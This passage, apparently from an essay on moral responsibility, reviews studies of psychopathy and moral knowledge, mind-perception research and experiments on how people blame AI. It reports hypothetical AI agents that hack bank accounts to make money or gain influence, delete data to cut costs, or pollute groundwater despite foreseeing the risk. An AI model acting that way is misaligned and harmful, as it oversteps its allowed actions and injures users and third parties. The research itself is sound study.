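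In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair tested whether prisoners could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Three-year-olds pass a version of this task when they say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Psychopathic prisoners did not reliably separate the two kinds of transgression. Unexpectedly, they tended to say that every transgression would be wrong, no matter who allowed it. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. Levy notes that the same answers could mean that psychopaths regard all rules as moral ones, and adds that Blair's sample was small and that later studies only partly replicated the result.

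Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that prisoners could not make a good impression by condemning everything. They told 109 offenders that exactly half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to identify those acts. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders performed, but some components of psychopathy and unrelated factors such as IQ did. The team concluded that there is too little evidence to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

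Levy objects that the new version measured something else, because Blair had asked prisoners for their own opinion, while Aharoni and colleagues asked them what most people would think. On his reading, psychopaths may know which acts people call wrong without believing that those acts are wrong. An anthropologist can likewise learn to predict which acts a community will call wrong without agreeing with any of its judgments. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if the task rewards spotting patterns in how other people talk. He also points out that the emotional component of psychopathy did predict worse performance.

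Researchers could help settle this by asking the same people both questions, or by asking each question to one of two similar groups. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that took the second approach with American online workers who varied in psychopathic traits. Some participants said whether they personally found the actions in a set of dilemmas acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. These participants were not offenders, so the finding may not apply to the people Blair and Aharoni's team tested.

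The largest body of evidence suggests that any deficit is small. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in total, that used two kinds of task. In one, people decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, for example by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway train. In the other, people rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife, and score higher if they favour general ethical principles over self-interest. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in the first kind of task and at 0.10 with less developed reasoning in the second, accounting for less than 3% and about 1% of the variation between people. Aharoni and colleagues' study of 109 offenders would more often than not miss a relation that weak, so its null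 result is compatible with a slight deficit.

Even the 0.16 is doubtful evidence of poor understanding, because people who would push the man off the bridge are choosing to save more lives, which some moral theories recommend. The individual studies also conflict. One from 1977 found that psychopaths reasoned at a higher level than other people. In 2010, Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as everyone else did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong and don't care. In a separate analysis of nine samples, Marshall and colleagues found preliminary signs that psychopathy goes with different moral priorities. Several studies found less concern about harm and fairness in particular.

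None of these tasks directly tests whether a person treats someone else's suffering as a reason to stop. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* similarly distinguishes knowing that an act is prohibited from appreciating its moral significance, and adds that the law relies on the concept of appreciation but leaves it vague. The evidence makes it hard to argue that psychopaths in general cannot tell which acts are wrong. The argument for excuse requires that they be unable to see why those acts are wrong, and whether this is true of some psychopaths remains open.

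### Whether contempt is enough for blame

T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert think these questions about ability matter less than they seem to, because they deny that blame depends on a demand the wrongdoer can understand. For Scanlon, blaming someone means judging that his attitudes toward other people have damaged his relations with them, and changing one's own attitude toward him in response, for instance by withdrawing trust or friendship. A victim can do that even if the wrongdoer could never understand her complaint.

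On this view, blame depends on what the wrongdoer's action expresses. If JoJo has a man tortured for amusement, he treats the man's pain as no reason to stop. Talbert argues that this is contempt, and that it gives the victim grounds for resentment even if JoJo could not have thought otherwise. The same argument applies to a psychopath, who can weigh reasons, make plans and understand that his victim objects, and who goes ahead because the objection carries no weight with him. A bear may cause just as much pain, but it doesn't weigh its victim's interests and find them worthless.

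Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether failing to see a reason amounts to judging that there is none. A man who has never seen that other people's suffering could matter may be more like the bear than Talbert allows. He does not dismiss his victims' interests, because it never occurs to him that they could matter.

Levy develops this objection while accepting, for the sake of argument, that blame depends on the attitudes an action expresses. In his account, an action's content depends on what the agent intends and on which facts the agent is aware of and takes to be relevant. Knowing of a moral reason and ignoring it therefore has more moral content than not registering the reason at all. If psychopaths cannot properly appreciate what distress is like for others, their violence expresses less ill will than the same violence from an ordinary person.

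Levy also argues that some psychopaths cannot intend the special kind of harm that only a person can suffer. To intend it, they would have to understand what a person is and why being one is valuable. He thinks they lack this understanding because they have trouble with mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. At most, their violence would express what an ordinary person expresses in harming an animal that is not a person. Levy thinks this should greatly reduce the blame they receive.

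If Levy is right, intent and moral understanding are less independent than they seem. A psychopath may aim to cause an injury and foresee it in detail, which is enough for intent in the ordinary sense. But he cannot aim "to harm a person", in the full sense of those words, because he lacks the concept. The rest of Levy's case depends on how severe these deficits are, and the weak correlations in Marshall's analysis suggest caution about attributing them to psychopaths as a group.

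### Different kinds of responsibility

Both sides of this dispute may be partly right if "blame" covers more than one response. Gary Watson distinguishes two "faces" of responsibility. The first, which he calls aretaic after the Greek word for excellence, concerns what an action reveals about the person. Calling JoJo cruel is a judgment of this kind. The second, accountability, concerns whether others may demand goodwill from the person and resent him for failing to show it.

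JoJo's acts of torture reveal much about his character, since they express values he endorses on reflection. We can call him cruel even if he cannot understand the criticism, just as we can call someone a coward who disagrees. Holding him accountable is harder to justify if he cannot understand what others demand of him. So an observer can consistently condemn JoJo's character while doubting that resentment toward him is appropriate. Scanlon and Talbert defend the condemnation well, and the argument for excuse is mainly an objection to the resentment.

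David Shoemaker, who worked with Faraci on the JoJo experiments, divides responsibility into three kinds. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses their character, meaning what they care about and are committed to, and the fitting reactions are admiration or disdain. People are answerable for an action if it reflects their judgment about what was worth doing, so it makes sense to ask why they did it rather than something else. They are accountable for an action if it reflects how much regard they had for others, and the fitting reactions are gratitude or anger. Shoemaker thinks accountability requires a capacity for empathy, or something close to it.

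Shoemaker uses this scheme to explain why psychopaths provoke mixed feelings. A psychopath who cheats a pensioner out of her savings may have a callous character that deserves disdain. He can often explain why he chose her and why he thought the plan would work, so it makes sense to ask for his reasons. But Shoemaker holds that if the psychopath is unable to take her feelings as seriously as his own, he is not accountable and anger at him is misplaced. The same three questions would arise for an AI agent only if it had something that counted as a character, judgment or regard for others.

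People who want to hold psychopaths fully accountable can object that the victim's anger seems entirely reasonable. Talbert would agree, because the victim is responding to how the psychopath treated her, whatever he was able to feel. Shoemaker can accept that her anger is understandable and that she has every reason to protect herself. They would still disagree about whether her anger should include a demand that the psychopath take her point of view.

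### How ordinary people judge JoJo

Wolf presented her verdict on JoJo as one that people would naturally share. Faraci and Shoemaker doubted this because their own students resisted the verdict. The students found it hard to believe that anyone could fail to recognise that torture is wrong, and accepted Wolf's conclusion only after much coaching about how isolated JoJo was.

To test this, they gave 90 students at Bowling Green State University one of three stories and asked how blameworthy JoJo was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The first story did not mention his childhood, and the average rating was 5.8. The second closely followed Wolf's story but added that the country was cut off from the outside world, and the average was 4.77. In the third, JoJo had the same childhood but spent a year in a developed country at 21 and saw leaders who treated their people with respect. The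 average was 4.93. The difference between the first two stories was statistically significant. Going by the published test statistic, the choice of story explained about 9% of the variation in ratings.

The students blamed JoJo less because of his childhood, but they still blamed him a good deal, and nobody who read Wolf's version called him blameless. The year abroad made no detectable difference. This surprised Faraci and Shoemaker because, if ignorance was his excuse, learning about other ways to rule should have weakened it. They suggest that students may have thought one year was too short to overcome his upbringing, but acknowledge that 30 people per story may have been too few to detect a difference.

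A larger experiment, reported in *Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014), used a more ordinary wrong. Tom, a white racist, sees that a Black man has fallen in the street and spits on him. In one version, Tom was raised to respect everyone equally and became a racist as an adult. In the other, he grew up on an isolated island where people taught him that he had a duty to humiliate anyone who was not white. Average blame was 6.68 in the first version and 5.40 in the second, with 84 participants in each group. The averages were 1.01 standard deviations apart, a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology.

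The same upbringing increased praise when Tom did the right thing. In two further versions, Tom went against his racist beliefs and helped the man up. Participants rated his praiseworthiness at 4.28 if he had learned equal respect as a child and at 5.40 if he had learned racism, a standardised difference of 0.65. The Tom who had learned racism as a child resembles Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he will go to hell for it. Shoemaker says on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) that he and Faraci have investigated this several times and found the same asymmetry.

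If a bad upbringing simply made people less responsible, it should have reduced praise as well as blame. Faraci and Shoemaker think participants were judging how hard it was for Tom to see what he should do. They compare him to someone whose teachers have always told him that the duck-rabbit picture shows only a duck. Nobody would be surprised if he failed to see the rabbit, and people would be impressed if he saw it at once. On this account, difficulty lowers blame by degrees, whereas Wolf's theory concerns whether a person has the ability at all. Participants seem to have assumed that Tom could have known better, though with more difficulty than most people.

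These experiments did not measure whether participants thought JoJo or Tom could recognise wrongdoing. *Blame Mitigation* (Daigle and Demaree-Cotton, 2021) measured this belief in 413 online participants, using a version of Tom's story which stated that he "truly is a racist" deep down. A bad upbringing still lowered blame, but only from 6.68 to 6.05. It also lowered participants' belief that Tom could recognise that his act was wrong, from 5.13 to 4.19 on a seven-point scale. Unexpectedly, the bad upbringing also made them less convinced that the act expressed his true self, although the story said it did.

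A statistical analysis suggested that both beliefs helped to explain the drop of 0.63 points in blame. Doubts about Tom's true self accounted for about 0.25 of it, and doubts about his ability to recognise the wrong for about 0.09. Participants answered these questions after rating his blame, so some may have chosen answers to fit their rating. *Good Selves, True Selves*, by Faraci and Shoemaker, discusses a tendency that may explain the larger figure. People tend to assume that others are good deep down, and so treat bad acts as less revealing than good ones. A bad upbringing may make that assumption easier to keep, because it gives people something else to blame.

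In a second experiment, Daigle and Demaree-Cotton told 302 people about a man who kicks and spits on someone who has fallen. Depending on the version, he acts out of sports rivalry, the callousness of psychopathy, or a paranoid delusion. The versions about illness emphasised that the illness left him unable to grasp certain reasons or be moved by them. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

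| Rating | Sports rivalry, no illness | Psychopathy | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How blameworthy he was | 6.75 | 6.06 | 4.33 |
| How able he was to recognise that the act was wrong | 5.02 | 3.86 | 2.59 |
| How far the act expressed his true self | 5.87 | 5.61 | 3.60 |

On average, participants slightly doubted that the psychopath could recognise that his act was wrong, rating his ability just below the midpoint of the scale. But they blamed him almost as much as they blamed the sports fan. This is close to what Scanlon and Talbert would expect, because participants saw the attack as a fair expression of who he was. It is harder to reconcile with the argument that being unable to recognise wrongness is an excuse, unless the participants who doubted his ability were not the ones who blamed him most.

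Daigle and Demaree-Cotton asked another group why a man's delusions or bad childhood did or did not affect how blameworthy he was for spitting on someone. Of 79 usable answers, 42% mentioned what he could know, understand or be motivated to do, and only 9% mentioned his true self or character. Another 35% rejected the idea of reduced blame, with remarks such as "A crime is a crime". The reasons people give therefore fit Wolf's view much better than a deep self theory, even though both considerations seem to affect their ratings.

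The delusion story also allows an indirect comparison between factual and moral ignorance. A man with a paranoid delusion is mistaken about what is happening, whereas the psychopath sees what is happening but fails to appreciate why it matters. Participants excused the deluded man much more. Faraci and Shoemaker observe that people ordinarily withdraw all blame when they learn that someone caused an injury out of ignorance, but that participants still assigned JoJo some blame. Both results suggest that a factual mistake excuses more than a moral one, as Harman's view predicts. But a delusion is also an illness that can make people act unlike themselves, and Daigle and Demaree-Cotton caution that the two men differ in many other respects. None of these experiments tested the difference directly by describing the same person doing the same thing and varying only whether he was wrong about the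 facts or about the morality of the act.

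## Do people see planning and telling right from wrong as one mental capacity?

The stories about JoJo, Tom and the psychopathic attacker all describe people who can plan but whose grasp of right and wrong is in doubt. Participants can follow such a story when a researcher explains it explicitly, but it is less clear whether they separate the two capacities unprompted. If they don't, someone who sees that an AI agent can plan may assume that it can also tell right from wrong.

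Psychologists have studied this indirectly. They ask people how capable various beings are of planning, feeling pain, telling right from wrong and so on. They then use a statistical method called factor analysis to see which ratings tend to rise and fall together.

### How factor analysis finds dimensions

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would produce the correlations between every pair of ratings in a set. Suppose several hundred people rate how well a robot can see, remember, feel joy and feel love. People who rate it high on joy also tend to rate it high on love, while the ratings for sight and memory vary together but largely separately from the other two. Two scores, roughly one for feeling and one for thinking, would then summarise all four ratings. Factor analysis can do the same with dozens of capacities.

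Each capacity has a loading on each factor, which shows how closely ratings of that capacity follow the factor. A loading near 1 means the ratings and the factor rise and fall together, and a loading near 0 means they are unrelated. When the factors are uncorrelated, squaring a loading gives the share of variation in the ratings that the factor accounts for. For example, a loading of 0.62 corresponds to about 38%.

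The result also depends on which capacities researchers ask about, how many factors they keep and what they call them. A survey with no questions about morality cannot produce a moral factor. Researchers usually also "rotate" the factors, redrawing the axes through the same data so that each capacity loads mainly on one factor. Some of the studies below use principal component analysis, a similar method whose loadings mean much the same thing.

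### Agency and experience, or body, heart and mind

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, including a frog, a baby, a chimpanzee, an accountant, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity and asked, for each of the 78 possible pairs of characters, which of the two was more capable of it. The team averaged the answers to score each character on each of 18 capacities, then looked at how the scores correlated.

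They found two dimensions, which they named experience and agency. Hunger, fear and pain had the highest loadings on experience. Self-control, morality and planning loaded on agency at 0.97, 0.93 and 0.82. For morality, participants judged which character was more capable of "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing", so the question combined understanding morality with being motivated by it.

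Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, doubted that this method showed how people think about mental capacities. In their first study, 405 American adults each saw a picture of either a beetle or a robot and rated it on 40 capacities. The psychologists chose these two because people disagree about what they can do, and those disagreements show which capacities people link together. They found three factors, which they called body (hunger, pain, tiredness), heart (embarrassment, pride, guilt) and mind (memory, sight, communication).

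Telling right from wrong belonged mainly to the "heart" factor, and working toward a goal belonged mainly to the "mind" factor. The same three factors appeared in a direct replication, in a study where each participant rated the beetle and the robot side by side, and in a fourth study with 21 entities ranging from a stapler to an adult human.

The table compares these results. The last column shows the estimated correlation between the two capacities, found by multiplying their published loadings on each factor and adding the products.

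| Study | Planning or working toward a goal | Morality or telling right from wrong | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues: compare 13 characters on one capacity | Agency 0.82, experience 0.55 | Agency 0.93, experience 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Weisman and colleagues, Study 1: rate a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities | Mind 0.62, heart 0.17, body 0.09 | Heart 0.62, mind 0.31, body −0.04 | 0.29 |
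| Weisman and colleagues, Study 4: rate one of 21 entities on 40 capacities | Mind 0.57, heart 0.41, body 0.23 | Heart 0.81, mind 0.25, body 0.17 | 0.51 |

### Why the method matters

Each survey by Gray and colleagues asked about either planning or morality, so no respondent compared the two. The correlation of 0.96 means that characters ranked high on planning also tended to rank high on morality. Adults, for example, ranked high on both, and frogs ranked low on both. But two capacities can be correlated and still be quite different, just as height and vocabulary rise together among children aged four to twelve because both increase with age.

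The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.83 between planning and pain, which few people would regard as one capacity. Before rotation, a single dimension accounted for 88% of the variation in the 2007 data and the second for only 8%, which means that a character credited with one mental capacity was usually credited with the others too. Some researchers have since argued that people place minds on a single scale, from no mind at all to a fully human one. None of the 13 characters was an obvious example of a being that plans well without knowing right from wrong, such as a psychopath or a chess computer, so the survey was unlikely to separate the two capacities.

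Weisman and colleagues asked more directly whether people who think a robot can work toward goals also think it can tell right from wrong. The estimated correlation of 0.29 suggests that the first belief only weakly predicts the second. The correlation is higher in the study with 21 entities, probably because people agree that adults have both capacities and staplers have neither, which aligns the two sets of ratings, as it did in 2007.

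To check whether the method explained the different results, Weisman and colleagues repeated the 2007 procedure with their own list of 40 capacities and found the same two dimensions. Telling right from wrong loaded 0.95 on agency and working toward a goal loaded 0.79, giving an estimated correlation of 0.85 between the two capacities. Each capacity had only 7 to 22 raters, but the result shows that the longer list alone did not produce the body, heart and mind dimensions. Weisman and colleagues suggest that people may use both schemes, one to compare beings and the other to think about what a particular mind can do.

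One objection to their first study is that it pooled the ratings of the beetle and the robot, so some of the correlations reflect differences between those two rather than links people see between capacities. The team had planned to analyse the two separately but dropped the plan because an analysis of robots alone can reveal only factors on which people disagree about robots. When they did run the separate analyses, the most reliable result was a division between emotional and perceptual capacities. This supports part of the three-factor scheme but does not show which factor includes telling right from wrong.

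The wording of questions about intent may matter, because "having intentions" did not group with working toward a goal. Its loadings were 0.54 on body, 0.35 on heart and 0.26 on mind, and in the study of 21 entities the three were almost equal. By the same calculation as before, having intentions correlated at just under 0.3 with both telling right from wrong and working toward a goal. Weisman and colleagues speculate that people associate intentions and free will with the self-started movement of living things. If so, someone who denies that a robot "has intentions" may partly mean that it isn't alive, and may still agree that it pursues goals.

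### Setting goals and pursuing them

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions but grouped the capacities differently. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, which included a robot, a rabbit and a city council, on 28 capacities. In the second, 415 online participants rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home care robot on 54 capacities. One dimension, affect, covered hunger, pain and emotions. Another, reality interaction, covered perceiving, learning, communicating and moving. The third, moral and mental regulation, included both moral capacities, such as upholding values, and the capacities to set goals and give reasons for one's actions.

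Malle chose how many dimensions to keep mainly by using parallel analysis. This method shuffles the data hundreds of times to remove real links between capacities, then keeps only the dimensions that are stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data. It produced three dimensions in both studies. Malle also argues that the capacities grouped together are not just near-synonyms, since deliberating and feeling shame, for example, mean quite different things.

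Malle thinks Weisman and colleagues' label "heart" is misleading because the factor also includes telling right from wrong and self-restraint. He considers his three dimensions broadly equivalent to theirs and attributes the remaining differences partly to which capacities each survey included. Wording may explain why the two studies grouped goals with different capacities. Weisman and colleagues asked about "working toward a goal", which a robot vacuum cleaner does. Malle asked about setting goals, which suggests considering what to aim for. People may connect moral understanding with choosing one's own goals but not with pursuing goals that someone else has supplied. Neither study tested this directly, but a survey that asked about both kinds of goal alongside morality could.

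The moral dimension divided in one case. Malle asked 159 people which capacities they would want a home or military robot to have, and moral capacities separated from social cognition, which includes understanding other people's minds. He also counts planning as social cognition, because it involves simulating one's own future thoughts and actions. This suggests that people can want a robot to plan without wanting it to make moral judgments, or the reverse. But parallel analysis supported only three dimensions, and Malle allowed five because the three-dimensional result made no sense. Moral and social capacities stayed together in two earlier samples of about 100 people each, who answered a similar question about home robots.

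These results differ on how closely people link the two capacities, but none of them shows that people can't tell them apart. They also concern general abilities rather than judgments about particular acts. A person may believe that an agent can plan and can tell right from wrong, and still judge that it didn't intend a particular harm.

### Later tests and other cultures

*Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a 2023 study, is one of several later attempts to settle the number of dimensions. It gave 181 people a scale of mental capacities, and the results supported the original two dimensions.

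The clearest evidence that people can see planning and telling right from wrong as separate capacities comes from Fiji. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, asked 388 North Americans and 291 Fijians how good "most people" are at 18 things based on the 2007 list. In North America, knowing right from wrong and making plans loaded on the same factor (0.59 and 0.56). In Fiji, knowing right from wrong grouped with being aware of things and understanding others' feelings, while making plans fell on a separate factor with thinking. The two factors correlated at only 0.21.

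Willard and McNamara connect the separation to the importance of social relationships in Fijian life. Their Fijian participants included indigenous iTaukei villagers, whose customs discourage speculating about other people's thoughts. There were too few villagers to analyse separately, but leaving them out did not change the factors. The result is still fragile. Only two capacities loaded substantially on the planning factor, and the Fijian ratings were noisier overall, perhaps because participants were less used to rating scales. When participants rated God's capacities instead of those of most people, knowing right from wrong and making plans shared a factor in Fiji as well.

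The North American result is also ambiguous. Everyone rated the same target, humanity, so the correlations reflect differences in people's opinions of it. Someone who thinks well of humanity might rate it highly on both planning and morality without believing that the two are connected.

A larger survey of adults and children in five cultures cannot answer this question because its 23 capacities did not include morality or social cognition, as Malle (2021) points out in *What the mind is*. He notes that these capacities formed a strong dimension of their own in past American studies that included them, and he expects the same elsewhere.

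Meng and colleagues (2026) asked hundreds of people in six countries when they expect 40 mental abilities to develop, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow*. Participants in every country expected abilities such as feeling emotions and detecting sounds to appear early, and abilities such as making choices to appear later. This is a different kind of grouping, because people can expect two abilities to appear at the same age without thinking that one involves the other. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, American adults judged the minds of infants and children, and the capacities formed four groups, including separate ones for social connection and negative feelings. The number of groups evidently depends a good deal on what researchers ask.

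### Wrongdoing as an agent harming a patient

The two-dimensional result has greatly influenced theories of moral judgment. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people understand wrongdoing through a mental template called the moral dyad, which pairs two minds, an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers it. An act can fit the template without having an actual victim, but the theory predicts that people will tend to perceive one anyway.

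The theory links agency to the first role and experience to the second. In the 2007 survey, respondents also said which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and which they would find it more painful to harm. Deserving punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. But agency in that survey combined planning, self-control and morality, so the 0.82 correlation can't be used to tell whether people would punish a being because it can plan or because it knows right from wrong.

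Studies of what people count as wrong offer further support. In one study, 51% of about 100 people from various cultures named killing, rape or another intentional harm when asked for an example of an immoral act. In another study, participants read about someone burning a flag and then rated either how painful minor injuries would be or how disgusting certain foods were. The more immoral they found the flag burning, the more painful they thought it would be to stub a toe or cut a finger. The food ratings showed no such link, so the offended participants were probably not just rating everything more negatively.

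Critics object that many acts seem wrong without harming anybody. For example, people condemn sex between adult siblings even when a story says that both used contraception and enjoyed it. Gray, Young and Waytz reply that people can still sense harm after being told there is none, just as a visitor to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon can feel terrified while knowing she is safe. The earlier finding that innocent intentions do less to excuse offences against purity is also hard to explain with a theory based on intent. Gray, Young and Waytz answer that disgust evolved to protect the body and still works as a rough warning of possible suffering.

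These replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. If people can perceive harm while sincerely denying it, their denials no longer count as evidence against the theory. Indirect measures such as the toe-stubbing question are a better test, but they still don't show that perceived harm leads people to condemn an act. Condemning the act first could also make harm come more easily to mind.

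Weisman and colleagues raise a different objection, that someone who asked only what the culprit did and what the victim felt would have a "skeletal" understanding of the event. Observers may also want to know what each person saw and believed, whether the culprit feels remorse and whether the victim provoked the attack. The template also omits moral understanding. It calls for an agent who intends harm, and a psychopath who attacks a stranger fits that role, so the template by itself gives no reason to consider excusing him. To explain why people blame him slightly less, the theory would have to treat knowing right from wrong separately from the rest of agency.

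### Moral typecasting

In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) proposed that the roles of doer and recipient of good or evil tend to exclude each other. Across seven studies, participants saw people who did good or evil as less vulnerable to having good or evil done to them. They also saw recipients of good or evil as less capable of doing either. On this account, people who see an AI agent as a culprit should find it harder to think of it as able to suffer.

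The best-known replication tests only a small part of this claim. FORRT's *Moral typecasting* records that a large project in 2018 confirmed that people hold an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult. The ratings were 0.95 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.80 in the original. But almost any theory would predict this result, because a baby cannot plan an injury or know that causing one is wrong. People therefore have good reason to excuse the baby whether or not they typecast. Critics have similarly argued that the characters in the original studies differed in other ways that could explain the ratings.

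*Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* challenges typecasting more directly. Across six studies, participants attributed less agency to people who had caused harm, whereas typecasting implies that people see wrongdoers as agents and should credit them with at least as much agency as anyone else. Dislike did not explain the difference, which seemed to come mainly from what participants inferred about the wrongdoer and less from a wish to punish him. Participants also thought that harmful people deserved less moral concern, and the lower agency ratings partly explained this. Typecasting also predicts less concern for wrongdoers, but because people see them as agents and therefore not as patients.

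Some of this conflict may come from treating agency as a single capacity. Someone who learns that a man spent months preparing a poisoning might judge him more able to plan but less able to tell right from wrong. A single agency score could then go up or down depending on how many questions it included about each ability.

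## Do people think an AI that causes harm intended or foresaw it?

The storage firm told its AI agent to cut costs, and the agent chose deletion as the means. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to judge a fictional case with the same structure. A man named Henry Brown asks a powerful, general-purpose AI to "generate money quickly" without saying how. The AI chooses hacking, breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank and causes millions of dollars in losses.

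Fifty people from the UK and the US rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. Blame averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for Brown, and foreseeability averaged 68 for the AI and 38 for Brown. They also saw the AI as more of a cause, and thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI than without Brown.

### Who chose the crime

In a second experiment, about 160 new participants each read one of three versions. One repeats the original request. In another, Brown tells the AI to make money by infiltrating the bank's accounts, and it does. In the third, Brown only mentions that he would like to fund a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank without being asked.

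| What Brown did | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown | Foreseeability for the AI | Foreseeability for Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 | 52 | 81 |
| Asked only for money | 74 | 50 | 69 | 42 |
| Asked for nothing | 73 | 49 | 69 | 41 |

The bank's losses are the same in every version, so the outcome cannot explain the differences. Blame depended on who chose the hacking. An AI that pursued influence for itself received no more blame than one that chose a criminal way to do what Brown wanted. Both AIs chose the hacking as a means, and in that sense intended it.

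Participants may have reasoned this way, but nobody asked them whether the AI intended anything. Intent and foreseeability came up in 26% of the written explanations in the first experiment, more than any other consideration. The version with the order also calls Brown "a malicious user", which alone could have led participants to blame him more.

Participants gave foreseeability ratings 17 points lower to an AI ordered to break into bank accounts than to an AI that thought of the idea itself, even though the first AI had at least as much reason to expect losses. They may have been rating who should have foreseen the harm, or who could have stopped it, rather than what the AI expected. The difference disappeared in a later experiment with a slightly longer story, so it may not be reliable.

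Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a human, and found that people blamed the human more than they had blamed the AI for the same act. When the request was only for money and the one who received it decided to hack the bank, blame averaged 94 for a human and a still high 74 for an AI. When the hacker was following orders, blame averaged 87 for a human and 47 for an AI. One explanation Carro and Lagnado offer is that a human can refuse an order, so a human who obeys probably shares the aim behind it.

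The longer story added the company that built the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the company had found in testing that its system could attack banks but released it anyway. In the version where he asked only for money, the company had skipped the tests. Adding the company lowered the ratings for Brown, especially when he had asked only for money, but left those for the AI largely unchanged. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants gave the company the highest foreseeability rating of all, although it had no part in planning the theft. They may have meant that the company should have expected some harm of this kind, not that it foresaw this particular theft.

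A final experiment split the AI into a language model, which interpreted Brown's request and directed the hacking, and a software tool that carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame and the model 70. They seem to have given extra weight to whichever part was closest to the theft, since they would have blamed the model more if they had mainly been looking for the part that formed the plan.

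### Knowing about harm and wanting it

Earlier experiments asked about particular mental states, but mostly in stories about imagined robots and simpler software. People's opinions may have changed since then.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, another company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The researchers also told participants whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. In one ending, a dry season left the water badly polluted and many people fell ill. In the other, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Each participant read one of the twelve combinations.

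Knowledge affected blame far more than the kind of agent did. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the kind of agent for about 4%. When participants were told that the robot knew, they mostly agreed that it did, much as they did for the employee and the company. This isn't strong evidence that people would credit a robot with foresight without being told.

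The question about desire is more informative, since the story left that open. Participants rated how much they agreed that Jarvis "wanted to pollute the groundwater". Average agreement was below the midpoint of the scale for all three agents, even when Jarvis knew what the fertiliser would do. Evidently people can think that a robot foresaw a harm without thinking that it wanted it to happen. But participants agreed more when Jarvis knew, so they seem to infer some desire from knowledge, as Cushman suspected his participants did in the welding story.

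Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people mean it literally when they say that a robot "knew" something. They showed participants four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people were speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the quotation marks or the phrase about information. Participants showed no such preference, and the pattern was the same for all three agents. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really attribute knowledge to robots.

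The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Participants rated each statement separately instead of choosing between them, so someone who thought the robot "knew" only figuratively could have agreed with all four. Many may not have noticed the quotation marks. Among participants who judged the robot, ratings of the statements with and without quotation marks correlated at 0.97.

The experiment also produced a result that Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. People usually get more blame when the outcome is bad, but participants blamed the robot less when the water made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm. When people fell ill, participants were also less willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution than that the employee did, although the story used the same words for both. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm occurs, people look for a human who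 can answer for it, and play down the robot's guilt so they can keep looking.

The effect is fragile. The difference in blame was only just statistically significant for a robot that knew, and fell just short of significance for one that did not. In another experiment by the same two researchers, 347 participants all judged a robot in a similar fertiliser story, and the outcome did not significantly affect how much they blamed it.

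### What a machine needs before people think it foresaw harm

The other experiment, in Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, varied how much the robot, Jarvis, could understand. Every version of Jarvis calculated a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater and used the fertiliser anyway. The simplest version had concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but no concept of pollution or human health. A more capable version had those two concepts as well, could converse, and formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most capable version also had something like emotions. It learned "distress", for example, by associating the word with a low battery or an overheated motor.

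Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it much less. This makes sense, because a robot without a concept of health can expect a chemical to reach the water without expecting anyone to fall ill. The two more capable robots received similar ratings, so adding quasi-emotions made no detectable difference. Kneer and Stuart think the important addition was the ability to represent other minds, but their design cannot isolate its effect, because both of the more capable robots also had concepts of pollution and health and could converse.

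People judged all three robots' actions to be about equally wrong. They apparently thought the simplest robot did something wrong even though they doubted that it knew the risk or deserved much blame. They also judged the farming company's actions to be less wrong when it used a more capable robot. They blamed the company less in that case too, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

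### Whether the machine acted intentionally

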